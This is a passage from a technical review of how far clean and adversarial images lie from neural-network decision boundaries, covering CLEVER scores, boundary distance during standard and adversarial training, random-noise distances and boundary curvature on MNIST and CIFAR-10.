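| FGSM | 0.1093 | 33 | 0.2743 | 1.4 |
| BIM | 0.0256 | 139 | 0.0329 | 12 |
| JSMA | 0.0550 | 65 | 0.0128 | 30 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0004 | 8,893 | 0.0005 | 770 |

Adversarial examples score lower than clean images in every row, though the ratios are smaller for scores towards less likely classes. Within each column, the clean images and the network are the same for every attack. The difference between a CIFAR-10 ratio of 1.4 for one attack and 770 for another therefore comes from the attacks, not from the effect of training on the clean images.

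The bottom row shows this most clearly. Clean MNIST images score about nine times as high as clean CIFAR-10 images, yet the Carlini–Wagner examples score almost the same on both, at 0.0004 and 0.0005. The distance the attack had to travel seems not to have affected where it stopped. The ratios of 8,893 and 770 mostly reflect the solver's precision. A solver that stopped twice as close to the boundary would double both ratios with the same network and clean images.

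The CLEVER score is biased toward low values when an input's top two classes are nearly tied. This exaggerates the effect, since the Carlini–Wagner attack is designed to produce a tie. But an input with two tied classes is on the boundary, so the low scores are not an error.

Averages over several attacks are no more informative. *Attack as Defense* gives an overall ratio of 4.8 for CIFAR-10, but FGSM contributes most of the adversarial total, and without it the ratio would be 25.

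#### Failed FGSM attempts

The FGSM row needs more caution because FGSM can fail. An image that keeps its correct label may still be far from the boundary, and counting it as an adversarial example would raise the average. *Attack as Defense* does not mention excluding failed attempts or images that the network misclassified before any attack, although the CIFAR-10 network got 19.7% of the test set wrong.

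The networks and attack tools came from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017). In that paper's tests, which used only images the network had classified correctly, FGSM failed on 5.87% of MNIST images and 7.03% of CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 2.74, which is consistent with the ε of 0.05 in *Attack as Defense*, since moving all 3,072 values by 0.05 gives a length of 2.77. About six or seven of the 100 supposed adversarial examples on each dataset may therefore have been failures.

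The spread of the scores is consistent with this. Calculated from the published 90% confidence intervals, the standard deviation of the FGSM scores is about three times their mean, or slightly more, on both datasets. For BIM and JSMA, the standard deviation is no larger than the mean. A few very high scores must be pulling the FGSM averages up. On MNIST, three failed attacks with the average clean score would be enough to produce the entire FGSM average.

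So FGSM's successful examples may lie much closer to the boundary than the table suggests. The CIFAR-10 evidence is weak in any case, because the intervals for clean images (0.20 to 0.57) and FGSM (0.11 to 0.44) mostly overlap. The ratios from 12 to 770 for the other three attacks are better evidence that the result depends on the attack.

FGSM's ratio of 33 on MNIST is harder to explain. FGSM does not stop at the boundary, and removing failures would only make the ratio larger. Perhaps a large step often moves a digit into a narrow region of the wrong class, with another boundary close by. If so, the first explanation could still be partly right, since training did not widen the region around an image that wasn't in the training set.

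#### A repeat with different attack settings

In their 2024 version of the experiment, Zhao and colleagues used only correctly classified MNIST images, and nearly all the attacks succeeded, which largely removes the problem of failed attacks. Clean images had an average score of 0.0069, compared with 0.0031 for FGSM, 0.0022 for BIM, 0.0003 for JSMA and 0.0001 for Carlini–Wagner. The clean average was about 2 to 69 times as high as the averages for the attacks.

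The clean scores in the second experiment are about 500 times lower than in the first, so something in the network or the scoring must have changed. The absolute values therefore aren't comparable, and the order of the attacks is more informative. BIM examples scored less than half as much as JSMA examples on MNIST in the first experiment, but about seven times as much in the second, close to the FGSM examples.

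A difference in when BIM stopped would explain this. The 2021 experiment used a version that stops when the label changes. Zhao and colleagues repeated it with the default settings of Foolbox, another attack library, and they report that BIM always runs for a fixed number of steps under those settings. The network and other settings also changed, so the two experiments don't isolate the effect of when BIM stops.

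### The same attack halted at the flip and run past it

Feinman and colleagues did isolate the effect of stopping at the first flip. They observed that BIM lets an attacker control "how far past the classification boundary a sample is pushed", and they tested two versions of the attack on the same networks. BIM-A stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image. BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps, well beyond the point where the label usually changes. Both fooled the network on every MNIST image and on 99.4% of CIFAR-10 images, so a difference in success rates can't explain the results. The BIM scores in the 2021 table come from BIM-A.

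They didn't measure boundary distance. They measured two other signals that they expected to distinguish adversarial examples from clean images.

One measure is the network's uncertainty. They ran each image through the network 50 times, switching off a random half of the units in certain layers each time, and recorded how much the outputs varied. Near a boundary, where two classes are almost tied, these small disturbances should affect the output more.

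The other is density, which is high when the image's values in the last hidden layer resemble those of many training images from the predicted class.

| | MNIST, BIM-A | MNIST, BIM-B | CIFAR-10, BIM-A | CIFAR-10, BIM-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ℓ2 length of perturbation | 2.62 | 5.37 | 0.48 | 2.14 |
| Uncertainty higher than for the clean image | 99.2% | 60.7% | 83.4% | 4.0% |
| Density lower than for the clean image | 98.0% | 90.5% | 76.4% | 98.8% |

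On CIFAR-10, the network was less certain about most adversarial examples than about the clean images they came from when the attack stopped at the first flip, but more certain about 96% of them when the attack continued. Both versions of the attack used the same network, clean images and direction for each step. The network evidently need not treat an adversarial example as a borderline case, though it usually does when the attack stops at the flip.

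This doesn't prove that the BIM-B examples lay far from the boundary, because greater certainty can come from a steeper score instead of a larger distance, as with the scaled linear classifier. But BIM-B's perturbations were also 4.5 times as long as BIM-A's, so its examples could have ended up farther past the boundary.

BIM-A also took coarse steps. With the step size of 0.005 listed in *Attack as Defense*, one step on CIFAR-10 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 0.28, more than half of BIM-A's average total of 0.48. If Feinman and colleagues used the same step size, most images changed label within a few steps, and the last step could have carried them noticeably past the boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack adjusts its result thousands of times, so step size doesn't limit its precision in this way. This is consistent with its much lower CLEVER scores.

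Density behaved differently from uncertainty. When Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST images through the attack, the density for the original class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the label changed. Yet on CIFAR-10, 98.8% of the images had a lower density than their clean originals when the attack continued past the flip, compared with 76.4% when it stopped there (BIM-A). The network assigned very high confidence to the wrong class for the images taken past the flip, even though they did not resemble that class's training images.

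Pushing an image farther past the boundary therefore doesn't necessarily make it harder to detect. A detector that combined both signals had an AUC of 0.811 for BIM-A on CIFAR-10 and 0.954 for BIM-B. On MNIST the order was reversed, with 0.972 for BIM-A and 0.821 for BIM-B.

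## The opposing view that training brings the boundary closer to clean samples

Mickisch and colleagues measured the distance from images to the decision boundary throughout training. The boundary moved closer to both training and test images for most of that time.

### Boundary distance at every epoch

Their main example is a convolutional network trained with cross-entropy loss on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes. At each of 40 epochs, they ran DeepFool on 1,000 randomly chosen training images and 1,000 test images and averaged the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of the perturbations. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added random noise and tried again until it succeeded, so the averages included every image.

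Before the first weight update, the training and test images were both very close to the boundary. After one epoch, they were much farther away. Their average distance then fell, steeply at first and then more slowly, and it kept falling late in training, when accuracy was barely changing. The averages for the two groups did not differ significantly at any stage. The distance also fell, but by less, in a fully connected network trained on MNIST, whose training and test errors were close to zero almost from the start.

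Whether training moves clean samples away from the boundary therefore depends on the baseline used for comparison. Clean samples were farther from the boundary after the first epoch than in a network with random weights, but they moved closer in every comparison that starts after the first epoch.

Mickisch and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers need to repeat the measurements on more varied networks and harder tasks. They list CIFAR-10 among their datasets but leave its results and the details of their architectures for a later version. They also want the DeepFool distances, which are only upper bounds, checked with stronger attacks or formal verification.

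DeepFool can overestimate distances, which affects the trend as well as the individual figures. Overestimates at the final epoch don't weaken the conclusion, because the true distances would be even smaller. But if DeepFool overestimated the distances much more after the first epoch than after the last, part of the measured decline may not be real. This could happen because DeepFool relies on linear approximations and the network's curvature can change during training. Running a stronger attack on the networks from a few different epochs would settle the question.

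Some support comes from outside image classification. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) derives an upper bound on vulnerability that rises with the number of training epochs, and tests it on Cora and CiteSeer, two citation networks of scientific papers. It recommends stopping training when accuracy under attack is highest, by which time accuracy on clean data is near its final level. The experiments measured accuracy under attack, not distance to the decision boundary.

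In Lyu and Li's MNIST experiment, distances to the boundary grew during very long training, which seems to conflict with these findings. But Lyu and Li compared networks only from epoch 38 onwards, and the published curves of Mickisch and colleagues end at epoch 40 (though they report that the trends continue with longer training), so the two experiments barely overlap. Distances might fall while a network is learning to classify its images and then rise very slowly long afterwards. This is only a guess, because the networks, attacks and learning rates also differed.

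### How a lower loss can go with a smaller distance

Xu and colleagues derived a formula for how fast the boundary moves away from a given sample. Let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to the sample, and let θ′ be the rate at which training changes the weights θ. In the ℓ2 norm,

speed = (∇_θ m(x̂) · θ′) / ‖∇ₓ m(x̂)‖₂

The numerator is the rate at which the logit margin rises at x̂. If it is positive, the old boundary point falls inside the class region, so the boundary moves outwards. The denominator is the slope of the margin across the input space at x̂, and dividing by it converts a change in margin into a distance. The margin at the sample itself, which determines the loss, does not appear in the formula.

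In the linear example with w = (3, 4) and x = (1, 0.5), the nearest boundary point is (0.4, −0.3) and the slope is 5. Increasing the first weight moves the boundary away from x at a speed of 0.4/5 = 0.08. Increasing the second gives a speed of −0.3/5 = −0.06, which means the boundary moves closer to x. Yet both changes raise the score at x and lower its loss.

Gradient descent on x alone would change the weights in the direction (1, 0.5), which moves the boundary away from x at a speed of 0.05. But training adds up the gradients of many samples. Another sample of the same class at (0, 1) changes the weights in the direction (0, 1), which moves the boundary towards x. The loss on both samples can therefore fall while the boundary moves closer to one of them.

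This shows that the distance can fall during successful training, but it doesn't explain why the average distance would fall. In a deep network, the distance is roughly the logit margin divided by the margin's slope between the image and the boundary. If the margins in the Fashion-MNIST network grew as its loss fell, the slopes must have grown faster.

### Cross-entropy loss and low-rank features

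Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, attribute the small distances between clean samples and the boundary to the combination of the cross-entropy loss function and low-rank features in the data. Their theorem covers linear classifiers with a bias b, a constant added to the score so that the boundary need not pass through the origin.

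Gradient descent treats the bias as one more weight. It therefore approaches the classifier with the smallest ‖w‖² + b² among those that give every sample a margin of at least 1. Minimising ‖w‖² alone would put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest samples, because the bias shifts the boundary without affecting the slope of the classifier's output.

Suppose the training set is (11, 1) in class A and (9, 1) in class B. The best boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 10, at distance 1 from both samples. It requires w = (1, 0) and b = −10, so ‖w‖² + b² is 101. Gradient descent approaches w = (1, −5) and b = −5, which reduce the sum to 51. The scores are still 1 and −1, but both samples lie only 1/√26, or about 0.20, from the boundary.

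The second coordinate is 1 for both samples, so it can't distinguish their classes. Gradient descent uses it as a second bias, and the classifier becomes five times as sensitive to it as to the useful coordinate. An attacker can then change the label mostly by changing a value that never varied in training.

The general theorem concerns training samples that all share a fixed value Δ_k along each of several perpendicular directions. If γ is the largest possible distance, and w and b are scaled as in the example, the distance after training is at most

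1 / √(1/γ² + b² Σ Δ_k²)

In the example this is 1/√(1 + 25), exactly the distance found above.

The last layer of a neural network is a linear classifier whose inputs are the features from the layer before. When Nar and colleagues trained a four-layer network on two CIFAR-10 classes using gradient descent with momentum, its features occupied only two of 84 dimensions. With Adam or batch normalisation, 20 dimensions accounted for almost all the variation. The last layer may therefore place its boundary unnecessarily close to the features.

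Nar and colleagues tried a loss designed to increase the distance between the features and the boundary, but it did not increase the distance in the input space. They suggest that the loss did nothing to limit the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers.

They had more success with a squared loss on pairs of images from opposite classes, which pushes the difference between the two scores towards 1. They compared a network trained this way with one trained with cross-entropy, using planes and horses from CIFAR-10. Both classified every training image correctly, and test accuracy was 94.65% with the squared loss and 93.65% with cross-entropy. On both training and test images, PGD found adversarial examples with small perturbations for the cross-entropy network but needed much larger ones for the squared-loss network. The result suggests that the choice of loss matters, although a failed attack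 doesn't prove that the boundary is far away.

### Theorems on convergence to non-robust networks

Lyu and Li proved that gradient flow tends towards networks that satisfy the KKT conditions for a large normalised margin. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) used this theorem in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* to show that training can leave samples needlessly close to the boundary.

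They illustrate the problem with d training samples in d dimensions. Each sample has the value √d in one coordinate and zero in all the others, and half the samples belong to each class. Two networks classify them all correctly with a logit margin of 1. Both have one hidden ReLU unit per sample, which adds to the score if the sample is in the first class and subtracts from it if in the second.

In the first network, each unit has a negative bias that keeps it off unless the input is close to its own sample. A small perturbation therefore affects only one unit, and the distance to the boundary is √d/2. The second network needs only half as much weight for each input and has no biases, so every unit except the sample's own sits exactly at its threshold. A small perturbation can then switch on all d/2 units of the opposite class at once, and their small contributions add up to change the label.

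With d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the first network's boundary distance is 14 and the second's is about 1.41. But the squared length of the weight vector is 1,572 for the first and 785 for the second, so the second's normalised margin is twice as large. The second network is therefore better by the measure that gradient flow favours, even though its boundary distance is a tenth of the first's. Biases lengthen the weight vector, and the normalised margin does not reflect the protection they provide in the input space.

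The theorem goes beyond this comparison of two hand-built networks. It covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width and makes the following assumptions:

- Gradient flow minimises the logistic or exponential loss, and the loss reaches zero in the limit.
- All m training samples have length √d, and each class contains at least a fixed share of them.
- The samples are nearly perpendicular. If p is the largest absolute dot product between two of them, m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)).

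Under these conditions, gradient flow converges to a network in which a single perturbation, added to one class and subtracted from the other, changes the label of every training sample. The perturbation's length is at most a constant times √(d/m), so it stays bounded as d grows if m grows in proportion to d and p stays bounded. Yet a network exists in which every training sample's distance to the decision boundary is proportional to √d.

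Image datasets don't meet these conditions. MNIST has 60,000 training images in 784 dimensions, and two images of the same digit are far from perpendicular. Vardi and colleagues proved a version in which only the samples with the smallest margin have to meet the conditions. They also trained networks on as many as d^1.5 random points, for d up to 1,000. A single short perturbation still changed the predicted label of every sample with the smallest margin, and these samples made up at least 92% of each training set. But both the points and their labels were random, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with images.

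*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to test samples. Its data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d, and every sample in a cluster has the same label. The training set can be much larger than d, but it must be large enough to include samples from every cluster.

Under these assumptions, gradient flow produces a two-layer network that classifies nearly all test samples correctly. But a perturbation of length on the order of √(d/k) changes the predicted label of almost all of them, even though a network exists that keeps almost all of them more than √d/8 from the boundary. Frei and colleagues compare the trained network to a linear classifier that adds up the directions of all the clusters. Like the network without biases, this classifier responds to a small change in every direction at once. With only a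 few clusters, √(d/k) is not much smaller than √d, and the theorem no longer shows that the network is non-robust.

The condition on cluster centres is still strong, and real networks have more than two layers. Both theorems also describe only the end of training. A sample could move away from the boundary throughout training and still end up much closer than necessary. The theorems undermine the argument that a growing margin in parameter space must mean a large distance, but they do not imply the decline that Mickisch and colleagues observed.

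### The effect of adversarial training

In a second experiment, Mickisch and colleagues replaced half the images in each training batch with adversarial examples made by PGD. The distances from clean images to the decision boundary jumped after the first epoch, as before, but then stayed much higher than in standard training. They declined slightly on Fashion-MNIST, starting at a later epoch, and rose slightly on MNIST, where the average ℓ2 distance was nearly twice that of the standard network. The attack used an ℓ∞ budget, so the training increased distances even in a norm it had not targeted.

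Both experiments used the same architecture and cross-entropy loss. The first network's decline was therefore not inevitable for a network of that size, and cross-entropy alone cannot explain it, because the data on which the loss is computed also matters.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found a similar effect on CIFAR-10, using 100 correctly classified test images and two kinds of ResNet, a widely used family of deep networks. Adversarial training increased the distances and made the boundary flatter. The training method mattered much more than the architecture or the test accuracy. (One sentence in the abstract could suggest that the distances shrank, but the results describe an increase.)

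The measurements in *Not So Robust After All* (Garaev, Rasheed and Khan, 2023) are less consistent. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 DeepFool distance was 0.17 after standard training and 1.18 after adversarial training with an ℓ∞ attack. For the smaller ResNet-18, the same change in training lowered the distance from 0.18 to 0.10. Yet the adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 57% of images correctly under an ℓ∞ PGD attack, compared with only 7% for the standard one.

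Garaev and colleagues therefore question DeepFool as a measure of robustness, which is also a problem for Mickisch and colleagues. But a successful perturbation is never shorter than the true distance to the boundary. If all the DeepFool attacks succeeded, PGD may have missed some adversarial examples. If some failed and the average included them, the figure of 0.10 does not measure distance to the boundary.

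#### Movement towards individual images

Averages can also hide movement in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues used their speed formula to look at individual images during adversarial training. They started with two partly trained ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, one from standard training (85% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack) and one from adversarial training (75% and 42%).

In each of two networks, one step of adversarial training on a batch of images moved the decision boundary towards some of the vulnerable images it was supposed to protect, which were correctly classified but less than 8/255 from the boundary in the ℓ∞ norm. The boundary moved towards 28.8% of these images in the first network and 29.4% in the second.

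The boundary moved away from most of the vulnerable images, which is the goal of adversarial training. One training step per network isn't enough to tell whether the same images lose distance repeatedly or whether the losses even out over a full training run. Xu and colleagues also didn't measure the speeds in a standard training step, so it isn't known whether 29% is high or low by comparison.

#### Training on the distance itself

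Xu and colleagues turned their formula into a training method, DyART, which includes the boundary distance in the loss and gives the most weight to the smallest distances. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) compared DyART with a simpler method that estimates the distance by dividing the logit margin by the margin's slope at the image. They added parts of DyART to the simpler method one at a time, including an initial period of standard training and an exponential penalty on small distances.

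The table gives the accuracy of four of their networks on CIFAR-10 test images. APGD-CE is an improved form of PGD, and AutoAttack combines it with three other attacks. Both had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean images | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple distance loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Simple loss with initial standard training and exponential penalty | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
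| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

AutoAttack shows that almost every test image was within 8/255 of the third network's boundary. That network looks the most robust under APGD-CE alone because that attack failed to find the boundary. Only DyART remained robust to both attacks, but it lost 16 percentage points of accuracy on clean images. Brooks and colleagues suspect that its advantage comes from calculating more accurately how a change in the weights affects the distance to the boundary. Using only a more accurate estimate of the distance lowered the simple method's accuracy under APGD-CE to 5.40%.

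Nar and colleagues tested their squared loss only with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, so its apparent gain in distance might also shrink under a combination of attacks.

### Training and test images compared

The lack of a significant difference between training and test images seems to conflict with membership inference, which depends on such a difference. Overfitting is the obvious explanation, but it could be meant to explain either why distances fall during training or why training and test images differ in only some experiments.

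Overfitting does not explain the fall in distances well. As Mickisch and colleagues point out, test error was falling at the same time, whereas an overfitting network should get worse on test images. The similar results for training and test images are further evidence against overfitting. If the boundary had been bending to fit particular training images, the results should have differed for images the network had never seen.

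Overfitting explains the disagreement about the two groups much better. Li and Zhang's tenfold ratio came from a network trained on 100 images, whereas Fashion-MNIST has 60,000. The MNIST network's training and test errors were both close to zero, so it could not have overfit much.

A rough calculation suggests that Mickisch and colleagues measured enough images to detect a modest difference. For a network trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the membership attack based on distance reached an AUC of 0.629. If the distances in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, their averages would be about 0.47 standard deviations apart. With 1,000 images per group, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.045 standard deviations, roughly a tenth of that gap. Such a gap would have been hard to miss, even though real distances are not normally distributed. The difference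 in Mickisch and colleagues' networks was probably much smaller than in the CIFAR-10 network.

Lyu and Li's experiment also fits this explanation, because very long training protected the training images more consistently than the test images.

Something similar happens in adversarial training. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) describes robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images can fall late in training, often just after a cut in the learning rate, while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. This accuracy is measured under attacks of a fixed maximum size and is not a direct measure of distance to the boundary, but its fall suggests that the boundary can move closer to many test images while the network remains robust on its training images.

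The two findings are therefore compatible. A membership attack compares two groups of images on the same finished network, so any earlier movement of the boundary towards both groups cancels out. An average over training includes that movement, but differs between the groups only if the network overfits.

Researchers could test this explanation by training one architecture on 100, 1,000 and 50,000 images and measuring both groups' distance to the boundary at every epoch. If the explanation is right, the gap between the groups should be widest for the smallest training set. The distance should also decline after the first epoch in the network trained on 50,000 images, where the gap is small.

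## Whether distance depends on the direction and the class considered

Mickisch and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the nearest point on the boundary, whatever its direction. Adding random noise instead measures the distance in a typical direction, which can be more than 50 times as far for a small colour photograph. Researchers who disagree about whether clean images are close to the boundary may therefore both be right. The distance also depends on whether it is measured to the boundary with any other class or with one chosen class, and this choice matters most for adversarial examples.

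### Random directions and the nearest boundary

In the linear example used earlier, the shortest path from the point (1, 0.5) to the boundary has length 1. Changing only the second coordinate requires a move of 5/4 = 1.25, and changing only the first requires 5/3, or about 1.67. A poorly chosen direction adds little distance when there are two coordinates, but a great deal when there are thousands.

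Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance d from an image with n colour values. Let w be the direction straight towards it and v a random direction, both of length 1. A move of length t along v brings the image t(v·w) closer to the boundary, so the image arrives when

t = d / (v·w)

The squares of v's components along n perpendicular axes add up to 1. No axis is special, so the square of the component along w is 1/n on average. The typical size of v·w is therefore 1/√n, and a typical random direction meets the boundary at a distance of about d√n.

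For a CIFAR-10 image, √3,072 is about 55, so a boundary 0.25 away in the nearest direction is about 14 away in a typical random one. If anything, this estimate is low, because half of all random directions lead away from the boundary, and half of the rest reach it only after a distance of more than about 20. The calculation also ignores pixel limits. A random move of length 14 changes each colour value by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many values would go out of range before the image reached the boundary.

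Random directions are also nearly perpendicular to one another. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) quotes a formula by which about 1,800 random vectors in CIFAR-10's input space will more likely than not all be at least 84 degrees apart.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general result. If an attacker is restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space, the shortest perturbation that reaches a flat boundary is about √(n/m) times as long as it is for an unrestricted attacker. With 1% of the dimensions, it is only ten times as long. They tested this on four networks with 1,000 test images each, and the average distances were within 10% of the prediction for every subspace size, down to 1% of n.

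The smallest of these subspaces still had about 30 dimensions on CIFAR-10, so the averages do not test single random directions. The proof covers single directions and curved boundaries, but only if the curvature is extremely slight. For one random direction on CIFAR-10, the boundary's radius of curvature must be more than 15,000 times the distance to the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same √n scaling for random noise and extends it to boundaries that are roughly flat near the image. It also reports that experiments agreed with this scaling.

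### From errors under noise to boundary distance

The calculation also works in reverse. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation σ, to every colour value. Its component towards a flat boundary also has standard deviation σ, however many colour values there are. If a share μ of noisy copies crosses the boundary, then

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the boundary is about 0.23 away. In the input space of CIFAR-10, the noise itself has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. The network classifies 99% of these heavily altered copies correctly, yet a perturbation less than a twentieth as long can change the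 label.

Even if the error rate under noise fell from 1% to one in a million, the boundary would still be only 0.48 away.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most images fell close to the formula's prediction for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with its boundary farther away than predicted. The agreement is approximate because PGD can overstate distances and the group searched only up to a distance of 1.

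If a share μ of the noisy copies of an image are errors, and μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This bound holds for a decision boundary of any shape. A flat boundary reaches the limit, so no other shape can give a larger median distance at the same error rate. The bound does not apply to the clean image at the centre of the noise.

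### Noise around clean and adversarial images

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, compared how noise affects the classification of clean and adversarial images. They made 100 noisy copies of each image and took the label the network gave most often. The noise changed each colour value by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how often this label was correct for networks with standard training, using 100 test images from each dataset.

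| Input | MNIST, without noise | MNIST, vote | CIFAR-10, without noise | CIFAR-10, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| FGSM | 9% | 16% | 17% | 16% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 95% | 0% | 71% |

Clean images almost always kept their label when noise was added, although the noise was longer than the perturbations that fool the networks. On CIFAR-10, the noise had a typical ℓ2 length of about 0.64, while the Carlini–Wagner perturbations averaged about 0.18. The same noise returned most Carlini–Wagner examples to their original class.

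FGSM examples mostly kept their wrong labels, as expected from the method's fixed step. Even so, when He and colleagues searched for the boundary along up to 1,568 random directions from each image, they found FGSM examples less robust to noise than clean images. Clean and adversarial images therefore differ in random directions too, but the size of the difference again depends on the attack.

Paiton and colleagues criticise how this search handled pixel limits. The directions were perpendicular at first, but clipping pixel values to the permitted range reduced the angles between them. When Paiton's group repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions remained perpendicular, so the search may have covered the space unevenly. The votes in the table do not depend on the directions being perpendicular.

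Of two networks, the one with the larger distance in random directions can have the smaller boundary distance. On MNIST, He and colleagues found that adversarial training brought the boundary closer to clean images in random directions, while the average Carlini–Wagner perturbation grew from about 2.0 to 2.5. Ford and colleagues found an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small perturbations better but did no better under noise. On CIFAR-10, both groups found that adversarial training improved both kinds of robustness.

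### Fifty perpendicular directions

If noise almost never reaches the nearby boundary, the boundary may be close in only one or two directions. Paiton and colleagues tested this by looking for many short perturbations of the same image. An optimiser searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found, keeping the colour values within range. The search stopped at 50 perturbations, and the optimiser found all 50 for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. It may have missed shorter ones, so the lengths are upper bounds.

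The next table shows how many of the 100 images changed label within a given ℓ2 length on two ResNet-50 networks. The counts come from dividing the published accuracies by each network's accuracy on clean test images, because the group chose only images that both networks classified correctly.

| Length | Standard training, 1st direction | Standard training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
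|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

After standard training, a perturbation of length 0.25 was enough to reach the decision boundary for 98 images in the nearest direction and for 89 in the tenth. The distance grew more and more slowly up to the fiftieth direction, and only beyond it did the perturbations become noticeable to the eye. After adversarial training, the distances were larger in all these directions, and the perturbations became noticeable at around the twentieth.

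The boundary could still have been far away between these 50 directions. To check, the group combined them at random and measured the distance to the boundary along 100 of the resulting directions for each image. The distances varied smoothly, and the boundary was much farther away between the original directions than along them in only a minority of cases. But the group left out every direction in which the boundary lay outside the permitted pixel range, which could be up to 60% of the directions for the network with standard training and up to 40% for the other network. The missing distances are probably longer than average, so the boundary may be less uniformly close than it appears in the published distributions.

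On CIFAR-10, the boundary is close in at least 50 independent directions, and perhaps many more, since the search stopped at 50. An attacker therefore has many directions in which a small perturbation is enough to cross it. But 50 is only 1.6% of the 3,072 input dimensions, so almost all the length of a random noise vector lies in other directions.

The results on MNIST differ from those on CIFAR-10, although Paiton and colleagues describe the two as largely consistent. After standard training, a perturbation of length 2 in the nearest direction changed the label of about 98% of MNIST images, the same share as a perturbation of length 0.25 on CIFAR-10. In the fifth direction, the same lengths changed the label of only about 15% of images on MNIST, compared with 92% on CIFAR-10. For more than 95% of the MNIST images, the optimiser found fewer than 30 perpendicular perturbations of any length.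 Many MNIST pixels are already fully black or white, which leaves less room for change. The idea that the boundary is close in only a few directions fits these digits fairly well.

### The curvature of the boundary

The 50 short perturbations found on CIFAR-10 suggest that the boundaries bend. With ten classes, an image has nine rival classes, so if the boundaries were flat, it would have at most nine to cross. An exact search would need no more than nine perturbations to use up every direction that leads to one of them, and all the remaining directions would run parallel to the boundaries. An inexact search might leave a few long routes to a boundary, but not 50 short ones.

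In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already measured such bending by computing the boundary's curvature at the point nearest each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images, for two networks. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. In 2026, Burfitt and colleagues relied on this result to justify converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances.

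The directions in which the decision boundary curves were largely the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected 200 of them, about 6.5% of the input space's dimensions. An adversarial perturbation's component in these directions had 60–64% of the perturbation's full length, compared with 25% for a random perturbation. Noise confined to these directions also changed far more labels than noise of the same length in the other directions.

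They also found more negative than positive curvature. Negative curvature means the boundary bends away from the clean image, so the region of the wrong class bulges towards the image. Paiton and colleagues found the same tendency near clean images after standard training, using 50 test images and ten directions for each. The curvature was stronger in the directions their attack had found than in random ones. Adversarial training reduced the curvature mostly in the attack's directions.

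A bulge in the boundary would explain why adding noise so often reverses the Carlini–Wagner attack. If the boundary were flat, at least half the noisy copies of an adversarial example would stay on the wrong side, so the original label could never be the majority. Inside a bulge, most directions lead back across the boundary. Even a slight curve can be enough, because noise moves the image along thousands of directions at once and the small effects add up.

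Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas for curvature were wrong. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every curvature should equal one divided by the radius. The formula that Fawzi and colleagues print fails this test badly because it uses the gradient without scaling it to length 1. A version that scales the gradient has exactly the average error that one extra zero among otherwise correct curvatures would produce. One zero among 3,072 values would not affect any of the results above. The older measurements are therefore sound if Fawzi and colleagues scaled the gradient in their code. They probably did, because the formula only works as the projection they describe if the gradient has length 1.

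### The boundary with which class

An image has a separate boundary distance for each rival class, and d(x) is the smallest of them. For example, when Ford and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.08 to a picture of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula for a flat boundary puts the poodle boundary 0.246 away, and an attack aimed at that class found it at 0.189. An attack free to choose any class found the nearest boundary, for "indri" (a kind of lemur), at 0.024, about an eighth of the distance the poodle attack found.

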